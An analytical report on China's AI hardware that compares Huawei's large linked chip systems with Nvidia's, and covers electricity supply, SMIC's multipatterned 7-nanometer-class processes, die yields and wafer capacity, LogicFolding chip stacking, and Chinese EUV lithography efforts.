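Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Every large AI cluster has a fast network that joins a limited group of chips and a slower one that joins the groups. Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 chips on the fast network. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, and its newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD joins up to 8,192 Ascend 950s.

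| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 72 | 384 | 8,192 |
| Cabinets | 1 | 16 | 160 |
| Peak computing power (H100e) | 182 | 303 | about 4,100 |
| Link speed per chip, each way | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 1,000 GB/s |
| Full speed between any two chips | Yes | Yes | No |

The CloudMatrix delivers a total of 300 petaflops at 16-bit precision, compared with 180 for the NVL72. It has five times as many chips, each about a third as fast, according to SemiAnalysis. But it draws 559 kilowatts, compared with the NVL72's 145, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports. Part of that power goes to optical links, which Huawei needs because the system spans 16 racks. It uses 6,912 optical modules, or 18 for every AI chip, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*.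 Nvidia's 72 chips are close enough together to use copper cables.

Epoch AI listed the SuperPoD for the last quarter of 2026, but Huawei says it is already in wide commercial use, according to ServerNews. Other Chinese companies have taken the same approach. Almost every major computing vendor at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 showed a large linked system, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

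The last row of the table matters more than the number of chips. A non-blocking fabric can carry data at full speed when every chip is sending to another chip at once, whichever chips are paired. The NVL72's network must therefore carry the full output of any 36 chips to the other 36, which takes 36 × 900 gigabytes a second, or about 32 terabytes a second in each direction. The CloudMatrix needs 192 × 400 gigabytes a second, or 77 terabytes a second. An 8,192-chip system with links of 1,000 gigabytes a second would need 4,096 terabytes a second, and Epoch AI finds that Huawei can't build a non-blocking fabric on that scale.

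The SuperPoD has a hierarchy of links instead. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Neighboring chips have short, fast connections, while data for a distant chip passes through links that many other chips share. The SuperPoD's 1,000 gigabytes a second is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may arrive more slowly.

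Huawei hasn't published the capacity of the shared links, so the effect is easiest to see in an invented case. Say the links leaving each rack can carry a quarter of what its 64 chips can send, and every chip has 10 gigabytes to send:

- If all the data stays inside the rack, sending it takes 10 milliseconds.
- If a fifth of it leaves the rack, it still takes 10 milliseconds, because the shared links have room for up to a quarter.
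- If all of it leaves the rack, it takes 40 milliseconds.

Software therefore has to place the work so that most traffic stays local. If each chip spread its messages evenly over the whole SuperPoD, more than 99% would leave its rack, which holds only 63 of the other 8,191 chips.

Nvidia's customers face a similar problem when a job outgrows one rack, because each chip then exchanges data with chips in other racks at 100 gigabytes a second, a ninth of the speed within a rack. But Nvidia's chips are stronger, so more of a job fits in one rack. Nvidia could also link thousands of chips in a hierarchy, though it has less reason to accept the extra switches, optical parts and failures.

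A non-blocking fabric is best for work in which chips exchange large amounts of data in patterns that software can't keep local. A hierarchical fabric can do well with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips leaves each chip with fewer to store and run, which helps when the chips are weak. This produces many tiny messages. Huawei says 96% are two bytes long, so the number of messages a chip can handle matters more than the bandwidth of its links. The software still has to keep as many messages local as it can. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's engineering could narrow the gap in real performance, but there are too few results from production use to say by how much.

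### Can electricity make up the difference?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave the best-known version of the electricity argument. When a podcast host raised China's lack of advanced chips, Huang replied, "Why can't they just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together because energy's free?" ChinaTalk rejected the argument, partly because China can't make that many chips.

Huang is right that China has plenty of power. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. Fortune (2025) reported that China keeps 80 to 100% more generating capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep 15% more. Data centers at Horinger pay about five US cents per kilowatt-hour.

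Chinese companies also build quickly. The energy company Envision finished the first 120 megawatts of a data center campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, in less than a year and at a fifth of the cost of comparable American projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*.

Huawei's systems need that extra power, because they do less than half as much computing per megawatt as Nvidia's:

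| System or site | Chips | IT power (megawatts) | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei 910C | 0.559 | 543 |
| Horinger | Huawei 910C and 910B | 170 | 476 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei 910C | 221 | 557 |
| GB200 NVL72 | Nvidia B200 class | 0.145 | 1,255 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 | 1,175 |

The figures for single systems and whole sites agree well, but they aren't independent, because Epoch AI uses published chip efficiencies in its site estimates.

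With 1,000 megawatts of IT power, an American data center as efficient as Colossus 2 would have 1.175 million H100e, while a Chinese one as efficient as Horinger would have 476,000, or about 40% as much. To catch up, the Chinese operator would need another 1,470 megawatts of IT power. A data center's total power is typically about 1.3 times its IT power, according to Epoch AI, so the extra electricity would come to about 17 billion kilowatt-hours a year. China could easily supply this, since it is 0.16% of what the country generates. At Horinger's prices, it would cost a little over $800 million.

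The operator also needs about 1.55 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's entire 2026 output, 1.5 million chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s, would fall a quarter short of matching one large American site.

Horinger's chips use about 1,500 watts each, including their share of the servers and network. At that rate, all of Huawei's 2026 chips would need about 2.3 gigawatts, or 2.9 with cooling. Once China has that much power ready for them, more electricity would not add computing power until Huawei makes more chips. China plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, an average of 300 a year.

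DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia, but the schedule depends on how fast Huawei can make them, according to TechNode (2026). That many chips would be about half of the roughly 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, and would use less than 300 megawatts at a site designed for about a gigawatt.

Cheap electricity doesn't save much money. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, Horinger's power costs about $100 million a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion to build and equip. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* also finds that electricity is a minor cost compared with the hardware.

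Huawei's newer chips won't necessarily do more arithmetic per megawatt. Epoch AI's projection for the next building at Horinger, which will use Ascend 950s, works out to only about 274 H100e per megawatt. H100e doesn't account for the 950DT's faster memory, which will help with some work. Nvidia, meanwhile, claims its new Rubin systems deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell.

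American companies have a serious power problem. New transmission lines in advanced economies can take four to eight years to build, and waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years, according to the International Energy Agency. Some developers can't get gas turbines until 2030. OpenAI has warned that an "electron gap" with China threatens the American lead. On the Chinese side, Global Times' *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* likewise argues that the United States can't fully use its better chips if it can't power them.

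Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, argues that energy will decide the contest, and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centers will be 49 gigawatts short by 2028. At Colossus 2's efficiency, that much power could run and cool about 44 million H100e, so the shortage would greatly slow growth in American computing power. That would narrow the gap without giving China any more chips. Heffernan also estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use no more than about a tenth of China's data center capacity by the end of 2026. Electricity could become China's decisive advantage if Huawei made several times as many chips while Nvidia's sat in warehouses for lack of power.

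### Idle and scattered capacity

China also doesn't fully use the chips it has. Tencent has estimated that average GPU use in Chinese computing centers is below 30%, according to the October 2026 report in ABC Color. The report doesn't date the estimate, separate state-backed centers from private ones, or specify whether the figure is the share of chips in use or the share of their peak speed. ChinaTalk assumed that about 20% of the national fleet is in use, based largely on conversations, so its figure may reflect the same industry impression.

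The state-backed centers spread so quickly that waste would not be surprising. The American intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP (2025) cite a Chinese count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024. They found plans for over 750 exaflops in total, compared with an official 2025 goal of 105. RAND's *Full Stack* (June 2025) names the inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies as one of the wasteful parts of China's industrial policy.

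Yet China's leading AI companies are short of computing power. In late 2026 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage could worsen over the next two years, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said training of its Hunyuan models would slow, according to Hindustan Times. A shortage can exist alongside idle chips if those chips are old, weak or scattered over many small sites. ChinaTalk found that the chips Chinese companies rent abroad sit in much larger clusters than domestic chips do, which is consistent with this explanation.

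The government is building a National Integrated Computing Network to pool computing power from public and private centers. This should work better for inference than for training. A user's question and its answer are small enough to send across the country, and local officials say more than 80% of Horinger's computing already serves Beijing, about 400 kilometers away. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data, and long-distance links are much slower than those inside a data center. If Tencent's figure means the share of chips in use, raising it from 30% to 45% would give China 50% more working capacity without any new chips, though mostly for inference.

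## SMIC's 7-nanometer-class chips made without EUV lithography

China could raise its working capacity once by making better use of idle chips, but lasting growth requires new ones. Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC for the logic dies of its Ascend series. SMIC prints them with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light because it can't buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that TSMC uses. Its newest process still packs transistors slightly more densely than one of TSMC's older EUV processes. SMIC achieves this density by printing the finest layers in several steps, which adds cost, takes up machine time and creates more chances for defects.

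### Why wavelength limits the pattern

A lithography machine is essentially a projector, as ASML's *Lithography principles* explains. Lenses or mirrors shrink the mask's pattern and focus it on the wafer's light-sensitive coating. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy.

Very fine patterns blur because light spreads when it passes through narrow openings. A mask with closely spaced parallel lines splits the light into several beams, and the closer the lines, the wider the angles between the beams. The lens has to collect at least two beams to re-create the lines on the wafer. If the lines are too close together, only one beam gets through the lens, and the wafer receives even light with no pattern. Light of a shorter wavelength spreads less, and a wider lens collects beams at wider angles.

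Engineers describe a set of lines by its pitch, the distance from the center of one line to the center of the next. The smallest half-pitch a machine can print in one exposure is:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k1 depends on the rest of the process, including the lighting, the mask and the coating. ASML gives the physical limit of k1 as 0.25. This limit arises because the two beams, when they arrive from opposite edges of the lens, form stripes with a pitch of wavelength ÷ (2 × NA), and half that pitch is 0.25 × wavelength ÷ NA.

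| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | NA | Smallest half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 (nm) | Smallest pitch (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 35.7 | 71.5 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10.2 | 20.5 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 6.1 | 12.3 |

An immersion machine has a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture (NA) above 1, the limit in air. EUV machines have a much lower NA, but their wavelength is 14 times shorter. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* describes the newest EUV machines, which raise the NA from 0.33 to 0.55.

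Factories can't operate exactly at the physical limit. In 2026, SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone chip and measured its layers under an electron microscope. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, report that several of its wiring layers have a pitch of 80 to 82 nanometers. This is about the finest pitch that chipmakers print with one DUV exposure, and it corresponds to a k1 of 0.28. The chip's finest layers have a pitch of about 32 nanometers, far below what one DUV exposure can print.

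### Double and quadruple patterning

Chipmakers get around the limit by using one printed line as a mold for several finer ones. Pflüger, Kline and colleagues (2019), in *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS*, describe the method for a test pattern that starts at a pitch of 128 nanometers and ends at 32. Ahmad and Wagner inferred the same two numbers for the fins on SMIC's chip, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current through its transistors. With lines and gaps of convenient widths, the steps are:

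1. Print lines 48 nanometers wide at a pitch of 128, which one DUV exposure can do easily.
2. Coat everything with a film 16 nanometers thick.
3. Etch straight down, which removes the film from the tops of the lines and the floor between them but leaves it on the sides.
4. Dissolve the original lines. Each leaves behind two thin walls, and the pitch is now 64 nanometers.
5. Repeat the coating, etching and dissolving with these walls as the molds. The result is lines 16 nanometers wide at a pitch of 32.

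The process is called double patterning if it stops after the fourth step and quadruple patterning if it continues to the fifth. The thickness of the film sets the width of the final lines, and chipmakers can control that thickness very precisely. Engineers call the method self-aligned because no second mask has to line up with the first.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning turns small errors into larger ones. If the original line is 50 nanometers wide instead of 48, the gaps between the finished lines repeat in a pattern of 18, 16, 14 and 16 nanometers instead of all being 16. A two-nanometer error in the first step therefore produces a four-nanometer difference between gaps that should be equal. Engineers call this defect pitch walking. Pflüger and colleagues studied samples with it and note that small differences in spacing can become large differences in depth when the lines serve as a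 stencil for etching fins.

The method also makes only long parallel lines, while a circuit needs short, separate wires, so more masks have to mark where the lines stop. In 2017 the Belgian research institute imec compared ways to make a wiring layer with a 32-nanometer pitch. The version without EUV needed quadruple patterning for the lines and three more masks for the breaks, according to imec's *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL*. That makes four exposures for one layer, plus the extra coating and etching. Replacing the three exposures for the breaks with one EUV exposure would cut the wafer's cost by 20%, according to Printed Electronics Now's *imec presents patterning solutions for n5 equivalent metal layers* (2017). Printing the whole layer with one EUV exposure would be simpler still, but imec expected the shapes to be very hard to get right.

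Each of these extra masks has to line up with what is already on the wafer. *Self-Aligned Double Patterning Friendly Configuration for Standard Cell Library Considering Placement* (2014) shows that when a later mask is misaligned, wire edges that lie against a film-made wall stay in place, but edges that depend on that mask move with it, making the wire too wide or too narrow. Misalignments also add up. If two masks are each typically off by 2 nanometers in random directions, features from one will typically be off by 2.8 nanometers relative to features from the other (2 × √2), which is more than a sixth of a 16-nanometer gap.

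Extra exposures also use up machine time. A layer with four exposures passes through the lithography machines four times, so a factory with a fixed number of machines can finish only a quarter as many of these layers as single-exposure ones. This limits SMIC more than most foundries because export controls restrict which machines it can add. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi patterning problems grow* adds that the extra masks take time and money to make.

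EUV exposures are also expensive, so double patterning with DUV can still be a sensible choice. TSMC's N6 process uses EUV but, judging by Ahmad and Wagner's measurements, probably still uses double patterning for several fine wiring layers. Doing without EUV becomes a bigger disadvantage as more layers need quadruple patterning and several masks to make the breaks in their lines.

### From N+2 to N+3

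TSMC made 7-nanometer chips without EUV before SMIC did, using only DUV in its original process, and other chipmakers had quadruple patterning in mass production by 2018. By 2022 SMIC was shipping chips made on a 7-nanometer-class process called N+1. Its successor, N+2, appeared in 2023 in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone chip. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that N+2 was said to copy TSMC's N7 closely. N+3 followed in the Kirin 9030, which SemiAnalysis took apart.

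Most of a logic chip is made of small standard blocks arranged in rows. A block's area depends mainly on the height of the row and the gate pitch, which is the spacing of the transistors along the row. SMIC reduced both by 9.5% between N+2 and N+3. The pitch of the finest wiring shrank more, from about 40 nanometers to 32.5, so SMIC went from double to quadruple patterning to make it.

| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Row height (nm) | Million transistors per mm² |
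|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 | 252 | about 93 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 | 228 | 113 |
| TSMC N6 | 57 | 240 | 108 |
| SMIC N+4 (estimate) | 54 | 198 | 138 |
| SMIC N+5 (estimate) | 53 | 170 | 164 |

The dimensions and densities come from Ahmad and Wagner, except the density of N+2, which is based on the assumption that its blocks differ from N+3's only in size. All the densities are theoretical values for a fixed mix of two common circuits, so the densities of real chips will differ.

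SMIC's gains in density come from changes in transistor layout as well as smaller dimensions. Each transistor has two fins, whereas the first processes to use fins had three or four per transistor. Using fewer fins saves space but reduces the current. SMIC also places the electrical contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor rather than to the side. TSMC's N6 process doesn't do this and is slightly less dense.

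The densest version of 18A, Intel's most advanced process, fits far more transistors into the same area than SMIC's N+3 does, even though the finest wiring on N+3 is tighter than the 36-nanometer pitch that Intel ships on 18A. These wires only make short connections inside a block, and Intel can space them further apart because it has moved the power lines to the back of the chip.

N+3 is also significantly less dense than the best 5-nanometer processes, according to *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* by TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to analyze them. Nvidia's Rubin chips use a still more advanced process, TSMC's N3P, which fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimeter, twice as many as N+3. At these densities, 800 square millimeters of logic could hold 90 billion transistors if made by SMIC or 179 billion if made by TSMC. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through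 2030 by improving its own processes while SMIC moves to N+4 and N+5.

Energy use is harder to compare. Huawei's fastest Kirin 9030 core uses 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. The manufacturing process explains only part of that difference, because Apple's cores are also better designed, and a core built for speed uses more energy per task than one built to save power.

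N+4 would probably be harder for SMIC than N+3 was. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that it could match TSMC's 5-nanometer density, but that at least one more wiring layer would need quadruple patterning. Engineers once feared that making 5-nanometer chips without EUV would require octuple patterning, which Semiconductor Engineering called a nightmare. In the N+4 estimates, SMIC avoids this by shrinking the building blocks in other ways. N+5 would require moving power lines and some contacts to the back of the wafer.

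Some experts doubt that this route is commercially viable. In the Korea Herald, Ahn Ki-hyun of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association calls EUV "effectively indispensable" below 7 nanometers, and an unnamed industry official says that repeated exposures don't make economic sense. Yet SMIC made a net profit of $479 million in one quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Most of the growth came from simpler chips, so it doesn't prove that N+3 is profitable. But those profits can help pay for N+3, and Chinese AI chip designers who can't use TSMC have to accept SMIC's prices.

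### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

The cost of a working die depends on the wafer price and the yield. The yield formula, *e*^(−*AD*) for a die of area *A* and defect density *D*, comes from dividing the die into *n* tiny patches. Each patch has a defect with probability *AD*/*n*, so the chance that every patch is clean is (1 − *AD*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches *e*^(−*AD*) as the patches get smaller.

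In Epoch AI's example, where 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimeters work, *D* is 0.26 defects per square centimeter, or about one for every 384 square millimeters. A phone die that size usually has no defects, but a 400-square-millimeter die has about one on average, and a 665-square-millimeter die has 1.7.

A standard approximation for the number of dies of area *A* that fit on a wafer of diameter *d* is π*d*²/4*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*), where the last term accounts for dies cut off by the round edge. The annual totals below assume 20,000 wafers a month.

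| Die area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Good dies a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 (phone chip) | 459 | 70% | 321 | 77 million |
| 400 (Ascend 950) | 143 | 35% | 50 | 12 million |
| 665 (Ascend 910C) | 80 | 18% | 14 | 3.4 million |
| 800 (near the largest possible) | 64 | 12% | 8 | 1.9 million |

The 950 and the 910C each need two logic dies, but the 950 has less silicon. The same 20,000 wafers a month would supply about 6 million 950s a year, but only 1.7 million 910Cs. Although the 950 has a lower score in H100e, a wafer of 950s provides 12.7 H100e, compared with 5.5 for a wafer of 910Cs.

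This is very likely why Huawei shrank its dies. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies on a more mature process, so their large size did less harm. Huawei now has to rely much more on SMIC, and smaller dies waste fewer of SMIC's wafers.

The 70% is an assumption, and the results are very sensitive to it. If only half of SMIC's phone dies worked, the yield would drop to 13% for the 950's dies and to 3.5% for the 910C's. The 20,000 wafers would then supply about 2.3 million 950s a year, or just 330,000 910Cs. The formula may also underestimate the yield of large dies. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and a designer can often switch off a faulty part of an AI chip and sell the rest. But some good dies are lost later, during packaging.

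The table also shows why SMIC has had reason to favor phones. A wafer would produce 321 good phone chips or enough dies for only seven 910Cs. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a SemiAnalysis analysis, says SMIC gave a relatively small share of its capacity to Ascend dies for this reason.

### Does SMIC have enough capacity?

Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that high-bandwidth memory would soon replace SMIC as the main limit on Huawei's AI chips. They estimated SMIC's capacity for processes of 7 nanometers and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They wrote that Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions" of Ascend dies a month. That can't be right for dies the size of the 910C's, because 20,000 wafers with 80 dies each would produce only 1.6 million even if every die worked.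 Millions of dies a year is plausible.

Other estimates of SMIC's capacity are much lower. In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put China's output of such advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers a month, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). Chinese chipmakers wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years and add another 500,000 by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports that the bank UBS estimated China's capacity at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for all processes of 28 nanometers and below. Only part of that can be 7-nanometer capacity, so the UBS figure is closer to Nikkei's than to SemiAnalysis's.

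The yields in the table give a rough estimate of how many wafers Huawei needs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 910Cs in 2026. The 950s would need about 3,500 wafers a month, and the 910Cs another 5,100 if SMIC makes all their dies. Huawei also sells tens of millions of phones a year, and chips for 40 million phones would take another 10,400 wafers a month, bringing the total to about 19,000.

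Huawei alone could fill nearly all of SMIC's advanced production lines if Nikkei is right, but would use about a third of them if SemiAnalysis is right. Either way, Huawei can get enough logic dies for its expected 2026 output as long as SMIC gives it priority. That supports what Patel and colleagues argue about Huawei, but it doesn't mean that China as a whole has plenty of capacity.

Huawei's competitors have more reason to worry about SMIC's limited capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls it a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than Chinese design ability. In late 2026 Hindustan Times also described SMIC's capacity as limited and slow to expand, largely because the company has trouble getting advanced tools. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC co-chief executive Zhao Haijun told analysts in early 2026 that the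 company had bought some key equipment but might not be able to use it that year because the supporting equipment hadn't arrived.

SMIC's nearly full factories are weaker evidence of a shortage of AI dies. The company used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and couldn't meet all the demand, but Zhao said the surge in orders came mostly from chips other than processors, such as those that manage power in data centers. SMIC makes these chips on older processes, so they don't compete directly for its 7-nanometer lines.

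Wafers could become the main limit again if China solves its memory shortage. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the logic dies China could produce. At the 18% yield in the table, that would take 59,000 wafers a month, almost all the capacity they forecast for SMIC. Better yields and smaller dies would considerably reduce the number of wafers needed.

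More factories may start making these chips. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group, China's second-largest foundry. Huawei is also building its own factories. Sanctions aimed only at SMIC would then have less effect, though every new production line needs tools that are hard for Chinese companies to buy.

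### LogicFolding

Huawei also hopes to get more from SMIC's processes by stacking one logic die on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but about twice as many can fit in the same footprint.

Stacking logic also shortens some of the wires. Long wires slow signals down, so designers add small amplifiers, called buffers, which take up space and power. If a square block of circuits is split into two square layers of equal area, each side becomes 29% shorter (1 − 1/√2), and a signal that used to cross the whole block can instead pass to the other layer. This requires a huge number of connections between the dies. The solder bumps that join layers of high-bandwidth memory are too large to fit that many, so Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which presses the copper pads of the two dies directly together.

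For its first folded phone chip, Huawei reports 54% higher density, 41% less power and a 13% higher peak clock speed. Epoch AI points out that the last two gains come from different settings. Huawei measured the power saving with the chip at 2.5 gigahertz and 0.9 volts, while the older chip ran at 2.75 gigahertz and 1.1 volts. The power a chip spends on switching rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, so these settings alone would cut it by 39%:

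1 − (0.9 ÷ 1.1)² × (2.5 ÷ 2.75) ≈ 0.39

Nearly all the saving therefore comes from running the chip at a slower setting. The saving can be credited to folding only if the chip still does as much work at that setting, as Huawei says it does.

The density figures are also uncertain. Huawei's roadmap shows density rising from 155 million transistors per square millimeter in 2025 to 238 million in 2026. When it launched the Kirin 9050 Pro in October 2026, Huawei again gave 238 million but described it as a 28% improvement on the Kirin 9030 Pro, according to 24 Chasa's *„Хуауей“ представи серията смартфони Mate 90 с нови чипове Kirin*. That would put the older chip at 186 million. Both 155 million and 186 million are well above the 113 million that SemiAnalysis calculated for N+3, so Huawei must be calculating density differently.

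The difference affects how close Huawei seems to TSMC. Epoch AI uses Huawei's own figures, which reach 292 million by 2030, and finds that folding could let Huawei keep pace with the density of TSMC's unstacked chips until then. Ahmad and Wagner convert the roadmap to the usual foundry measure and get only 215 million for 2030, slightly less than TSMC's N3P already offers. They also note that other companies stack chips. AMD's MI450X, also counted by footprint, could reach 460 million in 2026, compared with 295 million for Huawei in 2031.

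The Kirin 9050 Pro may do little to test the hardest part of logic folding, which is splitting the logic itself across two dies. This is difficult because signals have to cross between the dies in the middle of a calculation. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026) describes the chip as the first mass-produced flagship phone chip to integrate logic folding fully. But *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) reports that a teardown found mostly cache and input-output circuits on the lower die. AMD already sells processors with cache on a separate layer. Huawei uses the chip only in the Mate 90 Pro Max, which could mean that supply is limited or that the company is saving its best chip for an expensive phone.

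Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an AI chip until the Ascend 990 in 2030. Yield is one reason to wait. A stack works only if both of its dies work, and a manufacturer that bonds whole wafers can't choose the good dies first. At the defect density used above, 49% of stacked pairs of phone dies would work, but only 12% of pairs of 400-square-millimeter dies would. A single 800-square-millimeter die would also have a 12% yield, so folding would lose the advantage that Huawei gained by making its dies smaller. Testing the dies and bonding only the good ones would avoid much of the loss, but the manufacturer would then have to place each die individually with extreme precision.

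Heat is a bigger problem in AI chips than in phone chips. A phone chip uses about 10 watts, or 7 watts per square centimeter on a die of 137 square millimeters. If two 400-square-millimeter AI dies side by side together used 500 watts, they would produce about 63 watts of heat per square centimeter. Stacking them would double that to 125, and the heat from one die would have to pass through the other to reach the cooler. Twice as much power would also have to enter through the same area. Large dies are also more likely to warp, which makes the copper pads harder to align.

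Stacked logic would also need more data but have no more room for memory around its edges. Huawei's eventual solution is to bond memory directly above or below the logic, so that data can enter across the whole face of the die.

China has some advantages in hybrid bonding. Its packaging companies have decades of experience, and the memory maker YMTC already uses the technique in its storage chips. Chinese companies can still buy most of the bonding equipment abroad. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch bonding-machine maker, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. These sales show that Chinese companies are investing heavily in hybrid bonding, though Besi's machines also serve other kinds of packaging.

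Nvidia is likely to stack logic in an AI chip before Huawei does. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chips to have stacked logic in 2028, using TSMC's 1.6-nanometer-class process, with more than 500 million transistors per square millimeter of footprint. Huawei's Ascend 970, due the same year, will probably have one layer of N+4 logic with about 137 million per square millimeter. SMIC would need better lithography machines to narrow that gap by making its transistors smaller.

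## China's attempts to build its own lithography machines

ASML can't sell SMIC an EUV machine, so Chinese engineers are trying to build one. They are also building DUV immersion machines, the older kind that SMIC already uses. By late 2026 they had a prototype EUV machine that generated light but had not made any chips, and a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun producing DUV machines in small numbers.

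### How an EUV machine works

ASML makes EUV light from tin. A nozzle shoots droplets of molten tin, each about 30 micrometers wide, through a vacuum chamber at 70 meters a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse then turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that the tin atoms lose many of their electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second, according to ASML, so the laser has to hit every droplet in a stream where they are only 1.4 millimeters apart.

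The weak first pulse increases the light output by spreading the tin into a wider, thinner target. The laser can then heat more of the tin, and more of the light escapes, since dense tin reabsorbs much of its own light. Without the first pulse, Cymer, the San Diego company that developed ASML's light source, converted only about 1% of the laser's energy into EUV light. With it, the company reached about 2.5% by 2013 and later about 5% (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017, *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*). Physicists are still improving the method. In *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas*, Polek, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used a first pulse to blow a thin cloud of tin off a foil and got up to 35% more usable light than from hitting the foil directly.

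A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light and focuses it at a point called the intermediate focus, where it passes through a small opening into the rest of the machine. The collector sits close to the exploding tin, and a deposit little more than a nanometer thick ruins its reflectivity, according to *High-power EUV lithography lightsources come of age* (Brandt and Farrar, 2009). A stream of gas carries the debris away. In ASML's current machines, the collector typically lasts well over a year, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*.

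Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine keeps the light in a near-vacuum and steers it with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has over 100 thin layers, and its surface is smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. If the mirror were the size of Germany, its tallest mountain would be a millimeter high, according to ASML. Even a mirror this good reflects only about 67% of the light. In an example from Fomenkov and colleagues, the light reflects ten times between the intermediate focus and the wafer, so only about 2% of it arrives (0.67¹⁰). A manufacturer whose mirrors each reflected 60% would get only 0.6% of the light to the wafer, about a third as much.

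The wafer lies on a moving table called the stage, which brings one field at a time, measuring up to 26 by 33 millimeters, under the light. Each field has to line up with the layers underneath to within a few nanometers. Engineers call this alignment error overlay.

ASML depends on other companies for some of the parts that are hardest to make. Zeiss has supplied the optics for all its machines since the late 1980s, and Trumpf, another German company, supplies the lasers. ASML bought Cymer, a maker of light sources, in 2013. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, according to The Korea Herald, and ASML makes only about 70 a year. Researchers began working on EUV lithography in the late 1980s. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines didn't come out until 2019.

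### How power sets the number of wafers per hour

Much of that delay came from the light source. The coating on a wafer needs a certain amount of light energy per square centimeter, so doubling the power halves the exposure time. Extra power doesn't shorten the time the machine spends moving between fields and changing wafers.

ASML and Cymer have published enough figures to estimate both parts. Chipmakers long expected to need 250 watts for 125 wafers an hour, according to the ERC Association's *EUV ERC Industry Partner Achieves Milestone in EUV Lithography*. Today's 600-watt machines process about 220, and ASML hopes to reach 330 by 2030 with 1,000 watts, as Evertiq (2026) reports. The first two figures fit this formula:

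seconds per wafer ≈ 7.5 + 5,300 ÷ power in watts

It also comes fairly close for a 40-watt source that Cymer tested in 2013, described in *Cymer pushes high-yielding EUV source to 55W* (2013).

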